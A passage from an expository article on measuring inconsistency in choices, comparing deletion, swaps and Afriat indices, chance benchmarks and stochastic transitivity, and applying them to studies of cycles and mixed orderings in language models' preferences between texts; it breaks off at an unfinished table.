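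This argument is reasonable if the score should measure how much worse the chooser ended up, but weaker if it should measure how often the chooser makes mistakes. A model that loses track of a menu of ten texts and picks the worst one has made one mistake, and it seems wrong to count that as nine.

### Severity and equal spacing

Critics usually object that the Houtman-Maks index ignores how severe each mistake is. Apesteguia and Ballester found examples of this problem in the chips and juice experiment. One participant's choices became consistent after two deletions but had a swaps total of 5. Another participant needed three deletions, each for a mild mistake, and had a swaps total of 3. The first participant is therefore more consistent than the second by the Houtman-Maks index but less consistent by the swaps index.

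Such disagreements were uncommon. Among the 58 participants who were not fully consistent, the rank correlation between the two indices was 0.97. The correlation between the swaps index and Afriat's was only 0.51. One participant had a fairly good Afriat score, equivalent to shrinking budgets by 12.5%, but needed three deletions and had a swaps total of 6.

The swaps index has its own problem, because it treats the ranks as equally spaced. Choosing the second-best text over the best adds one swap, and so does choosing the tenth-best over the ninth, even if the best text is excellent and the other nine are equally poor.

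Apesteguia and Ballester offer two variants in reply. In the positional version, the weight of a swap depends on the ranks involved. Suppose that passing over the top text counts as 3 and passing over the second counts as 1. In the example with three texts, picking B from the full menu then counts as 3 and picking C counts as 4, instead of 1 and 2. In the non-neutral version, the weight depends on the two options themselves. Whitfill and Slocum's payment ratings could supply these weights.

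These variants answer the objection only when someone has real information about the options. An analyst who makes up the weights is again relying on invented costs, and in the example could make the second mistake look twice as bad as the first or only a third worse. Equal spacing is also an assumption, but the analyst can't adjust it after seeing the results.

Near-copies are a bigger problem with texts than with groceries. If a menu holds draft B, draft A and four light rewordings of A, a model that wrongly picks B passes over five better texts, so the reversal count is 5. Without the rewordings, it would be 1. The deletion count is 1 in both cases, so deletions are the safer measure for menus that contain several versions of the same text.

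### Computing the counts

The triad count can be computed from each text's number of wins, so it is easy to calculate even for thousands of texts. Finding the fewest deletions, swaps or reversals is NP-hard, and for reversals this is true even when there is exactly one choice from every pair.

The swaps index is still manageable to compute, because one table holds all the data required. For each ordered pair of texts x and y, the table records how often the chooser picked y from a menu that also offered x. Ranking x above y adds that number of swaps to the total. Fifty texts give 2,450 entries, regardless of the number or size of the menus. Apesteguia and Ballester show that finding the ordering with the fewest swaps is the linear ordering problem, which economists had already studied to arrange industries by who supplies whom.

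A simple exact method works for up to about 25 texts. For every subset of the texts, starting with the smallest, the computer finds the fewest choices that an ordering can contradict. To order a larger subset, it tries each text in last place, counts the choices that placement contradicts, adds the minimum already found for the remaining texts, and keeps the lowest total. This is feasible because twenty texts have only about a million subsets, compared with about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings.

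With 50 texts there are too many subsets to check, so the minimum number of reversals is found with an integer program. The program has one yes-or-no variable for each of the 1,225 pairs and two rules for each of the 19,600 triads, which rule out circles in either direction. Two rough bounds can sometimes replace it. The number of reversals needed to match any given ordering is an upper limit on the minimum. Any collection of circular triads that share no pair gives a lower limit, since each triad needs its own reversal. The program is unnecessary when the two limits are equal, because they then give the exact minimum.

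Approximate methods also exist, but Shiozawa notes that their guarantees are better for finding the most arrows one can keep than the fewest one must remove. Guarantees on the arrows kept are less useful when a model is nearly consistent. Suppose a method keeps 1,100 of 1,225 choices when the true maximum is 1,200. The number kept is off by 8%, but the method removes 125 choices instead of 25, which makes the number of mistakes look five times as large.

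The Houtman-Maks index can't use the table for larger menus, because it depends on which conflicts come from the same choice. Cosaert and Demuynck compute it with a yes-or-no variable for each choice, to keep or delete it, and another for each ordered pair of choices, to record whether the first pick is revealed preferred to the second. A record of 1,000 choices then needs about a million variables.

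He and Hu (2026), in *Revisiting the Houtman-Maks Index*, reduced this to one yes-or-no variable and one ordinary number for each choice. Since GARP depends only on the signs of the cost differences, they replace the amounts in Afriat's inequalities with convenient ones. With three purchases, their rules are as follows:

- If the buyer could have afforded bundle j with money to spare when buying bundle i, the number for j must be at least ¼ lower than the number for i.
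- If bundle j would have cost exactly as much as bundle i, the number for j can't be higher.
- If bundle j was too expensive, the number for j may be up to ¾ higher.

The buyer of coffee, tea and cocoa had money to spare at every step of the cycle, so the numbers would have to fall by ¼ three times and still end where they started. That is impossible, so the program has to delete a purchase. A cycle with one unaffordable step requires no deletion, because a rise of ¾ at that step is enough to make up for the two falls of ¼.

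He and Hu tested the method on 119 simulated records of slightly noisy buyers, with 200 to 1,000 purchases each. It solved all of them, in 33 seconds on average. Demuynck and Rehbeck's earlier program averaged 23 minutes and reached the one-hour limit on every record of 1,000 purchases. For one record of 500, rounding in the solver led it to report that 487 purchases were consistent with one another, when the correct number was 486.

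Records from random buyers were much harder to solve. The new method solved 40 of 60, but none with five goods and 500 or more purchases. So an exact score is easiest to get for nearly consistent choosers.

He and Hu extend their method to finite menus, but only when the options are bundles of goods. A similar program for texts gives each of n texts a score between 0 and 1. On every menu the program keeps, the chosen text must score at least 1/n higher than each of the others. The program needs one yes-or-no variable per menu and one score per text. He and Hu's timings are only a rough guide to how fast it would run.

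### Finding the ordering behind noisy choices

Language models' answers are usually partly random, so the best-fitting ordering may not be the true one. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the swaps index recovers a chooser's true ordering if, for any two options, the chooser picks the better one at least as often as the worse one across all the menus that offer both. This condition holds for choosers who add random noise to a fixed utility, and for those who usually take the best option but occasionally pick another at random.

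The Houtman-Maks index can fail under the same condition. Suppose that a chooser's true ordering is A, B, C, and that 30 choices turn out like this:

| Menu | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B, C (10 times) | – | 4 | 6 |
| A, B, C (20 times) | 12 | 7 | 1 |

The ordering A, B, C requires 14 deletions and A, C, B requires only 12, so the Houtman-Maks index ranks C above B. A, B, C requires 15 swaps and A, C, B requires 19, so the swaps index correctly ranks B above C. The swaps index differs because it takes into account that the chooser took B from the full menu seven times and C only once. These picks add equally to both deletion counts, since each is a mistake under either ordering.

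The condition fails if the chooser tends to overlook good options, as in the model of limited attention that Lu and Netzer (2023) give in *The Swaps Index for Consumer Choice*. They also study choosers who respond to how the options appear, and find that the swaps approach can still work if these effects average out. For language models, this is another reason to show each menu in several orders. If the best text always comes last and the model favours the first position, the ranking with the fewest swaps may simply reflect the layout.

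### Choosers who are indifferent or use two systems

Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, object that the swaps index doesn't allow for indifference. Someone who likes all the options equally and picks at random gets the worst possible score. For any pick from any menu, each of the other options ranks above it in half of all orderings, so the average number of options ranked above the pick is half the number of other options. The best ordering can't do worse than this average, and when all picks are equally frequent, no ordering does better.

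This has the odd effect of making a chooser whose choices reliably go in a circle look more consistent than one who is indifferent. A chooser who always picks A over B, B over C and C over A has a swaps index of one third per choice, while one who is indifferent between the three and flips a coin has an index of one half.

The alternative proposed by Ok and Tserenjigmid turns choice frequencies into choice sets. For a threshold λ between 0 and 1, an option belongs to a menu's choice set if the chooser picks it at least λ times as often as the option picked most often from that menu. Their index is the share of thresholds at which the choice sets fit one transitive preference, which may leave some options unranked.

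In one of their examples, a chooser picks A over B four times in five, B over C two times in three, and C over A two times in three. When offered all three, the chooser picks A and C with probability 6/13 each and B with probability 1/13. At thresholds above ½, the choice sets for the pairs form a cycle. Between ¼ and ½, only the preference for A over B remains, and the choice sets are consistent. Between ⅙ and ¼, the pairs show no preferences, but B is still missing from the choice set of the full menu, so the choice sets are inconsistent. Below ⅙, every choice set includes all the available options, which is consistent. The two consistent ranges have lengths ¼ and ⅙, so the index is their sum, 5/12.

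On this measure, the coin flipper gets a perfect score and the chooser who always chooses in a cycle gets zero. But rewarding random choice this way is risky when testing language models, because a model that always picks the first option would also get a perfect score if the researcher varies the order of the options. The measure is also useless for fixed choices, as Ok and Tserenjigmid acknowledge, because every chooser then scores either 0 or 1.

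Apesteguia and Ballester allow ties in an extension of their index if some options clearly dominate others. When the options are texts, drafts with planted errors could serve as the dominated options.

A second objection from Ok and Tserenjigmid is that the swaps index doesn't detect cycles in the frequencies. These two choosers show the problem:

| Pair | First chooser | Second chooser |
| --- | --- | --- |
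| A over B | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| B over C | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| A over C | 0.45 | 0.75 |

Both choosers average 0.85 swaps per round of three pairs, although the first chooser's majority preferences form a cycle and the second's follow the ordering A, B, C. The average is 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.55 for the first chooser and 0.30 + 0.30 + 0.25 for the second.

For repeated choices between pairs, separating the inconsistency due to minority answers from that due to cycles is more informative than reporting only the total. If every majority preference fitted one ordering, the first chooser would still have 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.45 = 0.75 swaps from minority answers. The cycle adds the remaining 0.10, which is twice the overridden margin of 0.05 for the same cycle in the previous section. The second chooser's 0.85 comes entirely from minority answers.

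Masatlioglu and Vu (2025) also criticise the swaps index in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*. In their model, a chooser deliberates with probability α and picks the best option. Otherwise the chooser answers quickly by Luce's rule, with weights that may favour other options. Masatlioglu and Vu argue that the index can get worse as α rises, even though the chooser then makes more rational decisions.

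A single pair is enough to show this. Suppose that B is the better text, but the quick system picks A nine times in ten:

| Probability of deliberating (α) | Share of choices for B | Swaps per choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

When α is 0, the chooser nearly always picks A, the wrong text, and the index is low because the choices fit an ordering with A on top. As α rises and the chooser deliberates more, its choices at first become more mixed, which raises the index. The index falls only after α passes about 0.44, where the chooser starts to pick B more often than A.

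The example is a good reason not to use the swaps index to measure how well someone chooses. It is a weaker objection to using the index to measure consistency, because a single ordering fits a chooser who switches between two systems less well than one who always uses the quick system. The same could happen with a language model that reasons before some answers and not others, so a researcher who wants to compare scores should keep the reasoning setting fixed.

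## How much inconsistency chance, noise and mixed orderings produce

Suppose a model chooses from every pair of five drafts, and one ordering explains nine of its ten choices, giving a Houtman-Maks index of 0.9. A model that flips a coin for every pair would score at least that high 59% of the time. To interpret a score, a researcher needs a chance benchmark, the score that random choices from the same menus would get.

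### Coin flips on pairs

A coin flipper comparing three drafts in pairs can give eight equally likely sets of answers. Two of the eight are circular, so on average a quarter of all triads are circular, however many drafts there are.

For n drafts there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and so 2^(n(n−1)/2) possible records. Each of the n! orderings matches exactly one of them. The chance that a coin flipper's choices are transitive is therefore n!/2^(n(n−1)/2), which falls very quickly:

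| Drafts | Pairs | Chance of passing the transitivity test | Average Houtman-Maks index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.375 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.117 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 45 | about 1 in 10 million | at least 0.69 |
| 50 | 1,225 | effectively zero | at least 0.58 |

(The last two averages are what a coin flipper gets if we simply rank the drafts by number of wins. The best ordering fits better still.)

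Passing the test is very strong evidence of consistency with ten drafts but almost none with three. Adding the menu of all three drafts helps a little, because it cuts the probability that random choices pass from three quarters to one quarter. In the Houtman-Maks column, a score of 0.8 would be worse than chance with five drafts but far better than chance with 50. The share of circular triads is easier to compare across studies because its chance benchmark is always 25%.

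### Random spenders

For budget choices, the benchmark usually comes from a simulation. Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, proposed giving random spenders the same budgets as the real buyers and calculating the share who violate GARP, which is the power of the test. The random spenders follow a model by the economist Gary Becker, in which every point on the budget line is equally likely.

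By this measure, the two tea and coffee budgets are a weak test. A first-week bundle is affordable in the second week only if the buyer spent at least two thirds of the money on tea, the expensive good in the first week. Likewise, a second-week bundle is affordable in the first week only if the buyer spent at least two thirds on coffee. A random spender meets each condition with probability one third, so only one in nine violates GARP. The power rises to 75% if the buyer faces each budget five times, and to 97% if the buyer faces each ten times.

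The chance of a violation depends on what "random" means. With two budgets, it rises from one in nine to one in four if the spender instead picks a random mix of goods, with tea equally likely to make up any share of the units bought.

Power also depends on where real buyers tend to choose. Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013), in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, compare an experiment on sharing money with one on gambles. Fewer people violated GARP in the sharing experiment, but participants' choices in it clustered near the points where the budget lines cross, where a small change of mind is most likely to show up as a violation. Andreoni and colleagues therefore estimate power from the choices participants made, rather than from spenders who are equally likely to choose anything.

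Researchers often count a buyer as consistent if Afriat's index is above some cut-off, but this weakens the test. With the two tea and coffee budgets, 11% of random spenders fail without a cut-off, but only 7% fail with a cut-off of 0.9. There is no agreed cut-off. Studies use 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99, and Varian admitted to suggesting 0.95 mainly for sentimental reasons (Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues, 2021, *Are consumers rational?*).

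The economist Reinhard Selten's measure of predictive success is the share of real choosers who pass a test minus the share of random choosers who pass. It is near 1 if almost all real choosers pass and almost no random ones do, near 0 if both pass at about the same rate, and negative if random choosers pass more often. With the pass rates from Cosaert and Demuynck's chips and juice experiment, it is 0.55 − 0.005 = 0.545 for GARP and 0.83 − 0.10 = 0.73 for the loosest test. If a test has so many goods that 95% of random choosers pass, the score can't exceed 0.05 even if every real chooser passes.

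### Shuffling a buyer's own choices

Selten's measure describes a group. To judge one buyer, Cherchye and colleagues use a permutation test. They keep the budgets in place and shuffle the buyer's choices among them. For example, the mix of goods from week 1 might be paired with the budget from week 5 and scaled to cost exactly what the buyer spent in week 5. They then compute Afriat's index for every shuffle. If the buyer had picked mixes without regard to prices, the real record would be no more likely to score well than any shuffled one.

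In one example, a buyer with nine purchases has an index of 0.984. Of the 362,880 possible shuffles, 2.49% score at least as high, so the p-value is 0.0249, which rejects random choice at the 5% level but not at the 1% level. The test is valid for records of any length, but very short ones can't produce a low p-value. With three purchases there are only six shuffles, and the real record counts as one of them, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/6. In simulations with two goods and an index of at least 0.99, the test rejected random choice at the 10% level for only 55% of buyers with eight purchases, but for nearly all buyers with 20.

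The test has a blind spot that matters for language models. A model that always buys equal quantities of each good has a perfect index, but every shuffle of its choices is identical, so its p-value is 1. Cherchye and colleagues exclude such buyers by assuming that more of any single good is always better. Shuffling the shares of money spent instead of the mixes would detect this model, but it would miss one that always splits its money equally. (Seror's comparison of models' survey answers with random records follows a similar idea.)

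The permutation test can also distinguish between records with similar values of Afriat's index. In Chen and colleagues' study of Chinese supermarket customers, the average index was almost the same in the experiment and the shop. But in the experiment, 77% of the customers were significantly more consistent than their own shuffled choices, compared with 23% in the shop. Chen and colleagues conclude that supermarket choices are more random. They may be right, but a customer who buys meat and vegetables in nearly fixed proportions would also fail the test.

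### Longer records score lower

Afriat's index can only fall or stay the same as a record grows, and the supermarket data show how large this effect is for the same customers:

| Purchases in the record | Average Afriat's index |
| --- | --- |
| 6 (one season over two years) | 0.995 to 0.996 |
| 12 (one year) | 0.978 and 0.986 |
| 24 (both years) | 0.946 |

A researcher who tested one model on 6 budgets and another on 24 could easily mistake this decline for a difference between the models.

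Chen and colleagues tested whether customers' tastes change with the seasons. Pooling purchases can lower the index even when tastes stay the same, so they had to separate this effect from real changes. When they pooled each customer's spring and autumn purchases, the index fell 0.012 below the lower of the two seasonal scores. They then split the same purchases into two groups at random, and pooling those lowered the index by 0.009. Only about a quarter of the original drop therefore seems to come from a change in tastes.

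To compare a model that has answered 100 budgets with one that has answered 25, a researcher can draw many random sets of 25 from the longer record and average their scores. The two sets of budgets also need to be alike, because it is easier to choose consistently when the budget lines rarely cross.

### Near-ties and majorities

Language models usually give varying answers, and this variation can create cycles even when a single ordering lies behind it. Suppose that a model follows Luce's rule, picks A over B 55% of the time, and does the same for B over C. The rule then implies that it picks A over C about 60% of the time. If a researcher asks about each pair several times and records the majority answer, the chance of finding a circle is:

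| Answers per pair | Chance that the majorities form a circle |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 24% |
| 11 | 20% |
| 101 | 4% |

With one answer per pair, this model is almost indistinguishable from a coin flipper. Taking the majority of eleven answers per pair helps little. If the three drafts are exactly tied, the chance of a circle stays at a quarter for any odd number of answers. A set of 50 drafts of similar quality will contain many closely matched triads, so we should expect some circles among the majority choices.

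Majorities can also hide cycles. Suppose a chooser picks A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% of the time, and A over C 75% of the time. The majorities fit the ordering A, B, C, but a company that asks about each pair only once has a 19% chance of getting a cycle.

### Position bias that looks like a cycle

A model that always picks the first option seems perfectly cyclic if the researcher shows A before B, B before C and C before A, but perfectly transitive if the researcher orders the options in each pair alphabetically.

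A milder bias can also produce a cycle. Suppose a model's scores are 0 for A, 0.7 for B and 1.4 for C, and being listed first adds 1 to an option's score. If each pair is listed alphabetically, A beats B by 0.3 and B beats C by 0.3, but C beats A by 0.4. The model has a single ordering, C above B above A, and the cycle comes entirely from the order in which the options are listed.

Showing each pair of drafts in both orders equally often prevents order bias from changing which draft wins the majority. The bias adds to one draft's score in half the trials and to its rival's in the other half, so the draft with the higher score still wins more than half overall. But the bias pulls each draft's share of wins towards one half. If it is stronger for some pairs than for others, it distorts their shares unevenly, which matters for tests that use the size of the shares as well as the majority.

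### Transitivity for choices that vary

Psychologists have defined several versions of transitivity for choices that vary. Suppose that a chooser picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time. The versions differ in how often the chooser must then pick A over C:

| Version | Required share for A over C |
| --- | --- |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | at least one half |
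| Moderate stochastic transitivity | at least the smaller of the other two shares |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | at least the larger of the other two shares |

Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that the majority choices between pairs of options fit an ordering. The strong version holds if each option has a fixed score and the chooser adds the same kind of random noise to each score.

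Sensible choosers can violate strong transitivity. Ok and Tserenjigmid borrow an example from the psychologist Amos Tversky, about someone who can't decide between trips to Paris and Rome and tosses a coin. This person always takes Paris with a dollar off over Paris at full price, but still tosses a coin between discounted Paris and Rome. Strong transitivity would require them to choose discounted Paris over Rome every time. Their choices satisfy the moderate version, and it is hard to see any mistake in them. Choices between texts could easily follow the same pattern, since a draft and a copy with one typo fixed are much easier to compare than two unrelated drafts.

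### Condorcet's cycle

Majorities can also form a cycle when every single ranking behind them is consistent. Three voters rank three candidates:

| Voter | Ranking |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | B, C, A |
| 3 | C, A, B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each pair is a two-to-one majority, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Ramon Llull noticed this problem in church elections in the thirteenth century, long before Condorcet formalised it.

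A language model could behave like these voters. It might rank drafts by accuracy, tone or brevity with equal probability. If it keeps one ranking for a whole conversation, its choices within a conversation never form a circle, but the majority choices across conversations do. If it picks a new ranking at random for every question, a third of rounds contain a circle, compared with a quarter when choices are made by coin flip. Asking about all three pairs in one conversation could help distinguish the two cases, although a model may also stay consistent there by following its earlier answers.

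Any one ordering agrees with at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so in any mixture of orderings the shares for the three add up to at most 2. Condorcet's cycle reaches this limit, with three shares of two thirds. If a model picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 80% and C over A 55%, the total is 2.25, so no mixture of orderings can explain its choices.

Neither this limit nor weak stochastic transitivity implies the other. Condorcet's voters satisfy the limit but have cyclic majorities. A chooser who picks A over B and B over C 90% of the time, but A over C only 60% of the time, has transitive majorities but exceeds the limit, since the total is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.2.

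### A test on Llama 2 and Llama 3

*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) tested both conditions on ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, which are now several generations old. The models chose between gambles such as a 7/24 chance of $5.00 and an 8/24 chance of $4.75, which psychologists had designed to produce cycles in people's choices. Each model chose between every pair within five sets of five gambles, in both orders and six formats, with ten random seeds, for a total of 60,000 choices across the ten models.

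For each model, set and format, Song and colleagues computed Bayes factors comparing each form of transitivity with a hypothesis that allows any choice probabilities. A Bayes factor measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. Of the 600 Bayes factors, 11 gave substantial evidence against transitivity, ten of them against a mixture of orderings and one against weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 came from models that Meta had tuned for chat or instructions, and seven came from Llama 3 8B Instruct.

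A model with no preferences at all could also meet these conditions, even though they are demanding. With five options, only 12% of all possible sets of choice probabilities satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, and only 5% fit a mixture of orderings. But if a model always picks the first gamble, showing both orders gives a share of one half for every pair. Three of these shares add up to 1.5, well below the limit of 2, so the data support a mixture. For the untuned models, whose choices mostly favoured the mixture hypothesis, this explanation is at least as plausible as a stable taste for certain gambles. The models also had to answer with a single token, so they could not reason before answering.

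### Recovering several orderings from one model

In a study from September 2026, Chawla and colleagues argue that cycles in language models' choices come from a mixture of orderings. They tested seven open-weight models on four tasks: judging which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two American cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life.

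The researchers first used strong stochastic transitivity to check whether one ordering plus noise could explain the answers. They ranked the items by average share of wins and measured how far each triad fell short of the condition. They then simulated choosers whose chance of picking one item over another depended only on the gap between the items' average win shares. The models fell short by more than these simulated choosers in nearly every case, and the excess persisted when the researchers held the wording and order fixed.

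The excess was often small. Within fixed wordings and orders, the typical excess ranged from 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas, so the average shortfall beyond noise was less than ten percentage points. A model can also fail the strong condition and still have a single ordering, as the trip to Paris shows. Failing rules out one kind of noise, in which only the gap in scores affects how easy a pair is to compare. Position bias can also remain when the order is fixed, because alphabetical order produced the false cycle in the example above. The results that pool both orders exclude a bias of constant strength, but not one that varies from pair to pair.

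Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture with up to five sets of scores. For each question, the mixture draws one set at random. It then either flips a coin, with some probability, or chooses by Luce's rule using those scores. The table gives the effective number of orderings, which is 1 if a single ordering has all the weight and 2 if two share it equally:

| Model | Car dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
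| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

(An asterisk marks a fit that did not converge properly.)

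A mixture with more orderings always fits the same data at least as well, and an ordering and its reverse can together account for any choice from a pair. Chawla and colleagues therefore hid a fifth of the pairs at a time, fitted the mixture to the rest and predicted the hidden ones. In most cases the mixture predicted them as well as or better than a single set of scores, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and half-lives. This is the best evidence in the study that the extra orderings are real. The gains on jokes were small or absent, although five of the seven models supposedly had more than one ordering for jokes.

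The exact numbers of orderings are less reliable. When the researchers simulated choosers with known orderings, the method recovered up to three orderings well but five less accurately. Several of the estimates in the table are close to five, the most the method allowed. In eight of the 28 cases, the mixture needed only one ordering. One of these was OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, even though its excess shortfall there, 0.077, was among the largest in the study. Something other than mixed orderings, such as noise that differs between pairs, must have caused that shortfall. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate correlated noise from multiple orderings, and that nobody has confirmed the orderings independently, for instance by reading the models' reasoning.

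### Whether a mixture counts as inconsistent

Chawla and colleagues describe a language model as a "parliament of thoughts". Millions of people with incompatible values wrote its training text, and its answers might reflect several of their value systems in turn. On the car dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B had one ordering, which protected children and pregnant women. It resembled the main ordering in human participants' answers, which had 59% of the weight. Another ordering in the human data, which protected doctors and executives, had 26%, and averaging the two would describe neither group well.

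But the orderings the method recovers are not necessarily value systems. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked it third among the 50 cities in two orderings with a combined weight of 41%, and 41st in its main ordering. The mixture describes a persistent mistake about one city, and pluralism is no reason for an AI system to preserve it.

Switching at random between orderings can be a fault even when each ordering is reasonable. Ok and Tserenjigmid imagine a politician who tosses a coin to decide whether to act as a committed Republican or a socialist on the same issues. Each set of positions is coherent, but most people would call the politician inconsistent. Cherchye and colleagues go further in their permutation test, where a household can fit the definition of random choice even though each member follows a fixed rule. In one of their examples, Ann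 always buys two units of cereal and one of milk, Bob always buys the reverse, and chance decides who goes shopping.

The company choosing among drafts mainly needs to be able to predict which ordering the model will use. If the model ranks drafts by tone when the prompt mentions an upset customer and by accuracy otherwise, the company can score each situation separately, and may find the model consistent in both. If the model switches at random, the company sends a reply chosen by an ordering it didn't select. It then makes sense to count the mixture as inconsistent and report the separate orderings as a possible explanation.

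Choices from pairs may not reveal a mixture of orderings. A model that ranks the drafts A, B, C in half of its trials and C, B, A in the other half picks each draft half the time on every pair, as a coin flipper would. When offered all three, it picks A half the time, C half the time and never B, whereas a coin flipper would pick B a third of the time. Ok and Tserenjigmid's index gives the coin flipper a perfect score and this mixture the lowest possible score.

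## What models do when they choose between texts

Most experiments on language models' choices between texts offer two texts at a time, so they can detect cycles but not menu dependence. Two of the largest experiments found that cycles are rarer in more capable models.

*Utility Engineering* had 23 models choose between pairs of short descriptions of the world, drawn from a set of 500 that included "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The researchers showed pairs in both orders and averaged the answers, then checked how many randomly drawn triads were circular. For the largest model, fewer than 1% were circular, compared with 25% for random choices. The share fell sharply as models' scores rose on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

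The share of circular triads leaves open how many choices went wrong. With 500 texts there are 124,750 pairs and about 20.7 million triads. Imagine one model that follows an ordering, except that it picks each of the 21 worst texts over each of the 21 best. Imagine another that sorts the texts into five groups of 100, always picks from the better group, and flips a coin within a group. They have almost exactly the same share of circular triads:

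| Model | Circular triads | Choices to reverse | Houtman-Maks index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21 worst texts picked over 21 best | 0.98% | 441 | 0.996 |
| Coin flips within five groups | 0.98% | roughly 10,000 | about 0.92 |

A deletion count would distinguish these two models but not show which is worse. The model that flips a coin contradicts itself far more often, but only between texts of similar rank. The other model makes few mistakes, but they are very large.

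### Tasks that the models had to carry out

Wang and colleagues found a similar trend when models had to act on their choices. They tested twenty models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one experiment, each model chose from 900 pairs of questions, most of them from the website Quora, and had to answer the question it picked. In another, it chose from 720 pairs of professional tasks from OpenAI's GDPval benchmark and had to start work on the task it picked. On the questions, models that scored higher on an index of capability tended to have a lower probability of a cycle (a correlation of −0.67).

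Wang and colleagues did not remove position bias from this measure. The order of the options was random, so a model that always picked the first one would in effect choose at random, and about a quarter of its triads would be circular. Without the six models that had the strongest bias, the correlation on questions weakened to −0.60. On the professional tasks, the correlation without the most biased models was only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance. The trend on those tasks may therefore come mainly from weaker models that choose by position.

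Wang and colleagues defend the unfiltered figures by arguing that a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is true for a user who asks about each pair once, but the causes need different remedies. A company can cancel position bias by showing each pair in both orders, but this doesn't remove a cycle in the preferences themselves.

More capable models might also produce fewer cycles simply because they answer less randomly. In the example of near-ties in the previous section, a model that picked A over B and B over C 55% of the time formed a circle in 24% of single rounds. If it picked them 90% of the time, the figure would be 2%, although the ordering is the same. Wang and colleagues found that preferences do grow stronger with capability, and *Utility Engineering* reports the same for its models. Some of the improvement in coherence is probably this effect. A deletion or swaps index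 computed from single answers would have the same weakness. (Randomness isn't the only possible source of cycles, since Chawla and colleagues attribute some of them to a mixture of orderings.)

Counting reversals would be easy with these data. The 200 questions form 20 separate blocks of ten, and each model compared every pair within a block. A computer can find the best ordering of ten questions by checking only 1,024 subsets, so the exact Houtman-Maks index can be computed for every block. Choosing by coin flip would give an average index of at least 0.69.

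One experiment had models choose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 10 or 20 temperatures. Models preferred the shorter version more strongly for tedious tasks than for creative ones, and this difference tended to be larger in more capable models. Its correlation with capability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering. Among the nine that never do, it was 0.58, which was not statistically significant.

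This experiment can't reveal a cycle in the models' preferences. For most task types, it compared 5 items with 10, 10 with 20, and so on up to 80 with 160, but never 5 with 160. Some ordering fits any set of choices from such a chain. The experiment measures what the models prefer, but a researcher would need to add comparisons between sizes further apart to learn whether those preferences are consistent.

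### Improving one of the options

If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this with statements from *Utility Engineering*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each statement, making a seven-step ladder, and kept 100 ladders after checks by people and GPT-5.5. Each model then chose between every step and each of 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair, with half the trials in each order. This produced 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model picks the ladder statement as it improves, and a curve passes if it never falls.

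Across 16 configurations (models with reasoning switched on or off), an average of 59.5% of curves passed. When the models directly compared two steps of a ladder, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time, so they could tell which steps were better. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work may have overstated how coherent models are.

But their test is much stricter than a search for cycles. Suppose a model picks step 4 over a fixed statement in 18 of 20 trials, and step 5 over the same statement in 17 of 20. The curve fails the test because the share falls, but the ordering step 5, step 4, fixed statement fits all the majority choices. There is a cycle only if the share drops from above one half to below it, for example from 11 trials to 9. The model then prefers step 5 to step 4, step 4 to the fixed statement, and the fixed statement to step 5.

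Counting cycles among majority choices tests only weak stochastic transitivity. When a model nearly always prefers the higher step in a direct comparison, as these models did, moderate stochastic transitivity roughly requires a curve that never falls.

The pass rate counts both curves as complete failures, but a deletion index would treat the two drops differently. The seven steps and one fixed statement make 28 pairs. If the rest of each curve is in order, the drop from 18 to 17 requires no reversal of a majority choice, and the drop from 11 to 9 requires one, which gives a Houtman-Maks index of 27/28, or 0.96. Most of the drops were probably small, because the closest curve that never changes direction accounted for 93% of the variation on average.

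The test can also be too easy. A flat curve passes, so a model that always picks the first option listed would get a perfect score. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80.1%, but only 58.0% of its curves showed a statistically significant trend, so at least 22% therefore passed without a clear rise. Some of these curves may be sensible, because a model that ranks all seven steps above the fixed statement should pick them every time. But such a curve is little evidence that the model would respond correctly to a closer comparison.

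The pass rates did not rise steadily with capability:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
| --- | --- | --- |
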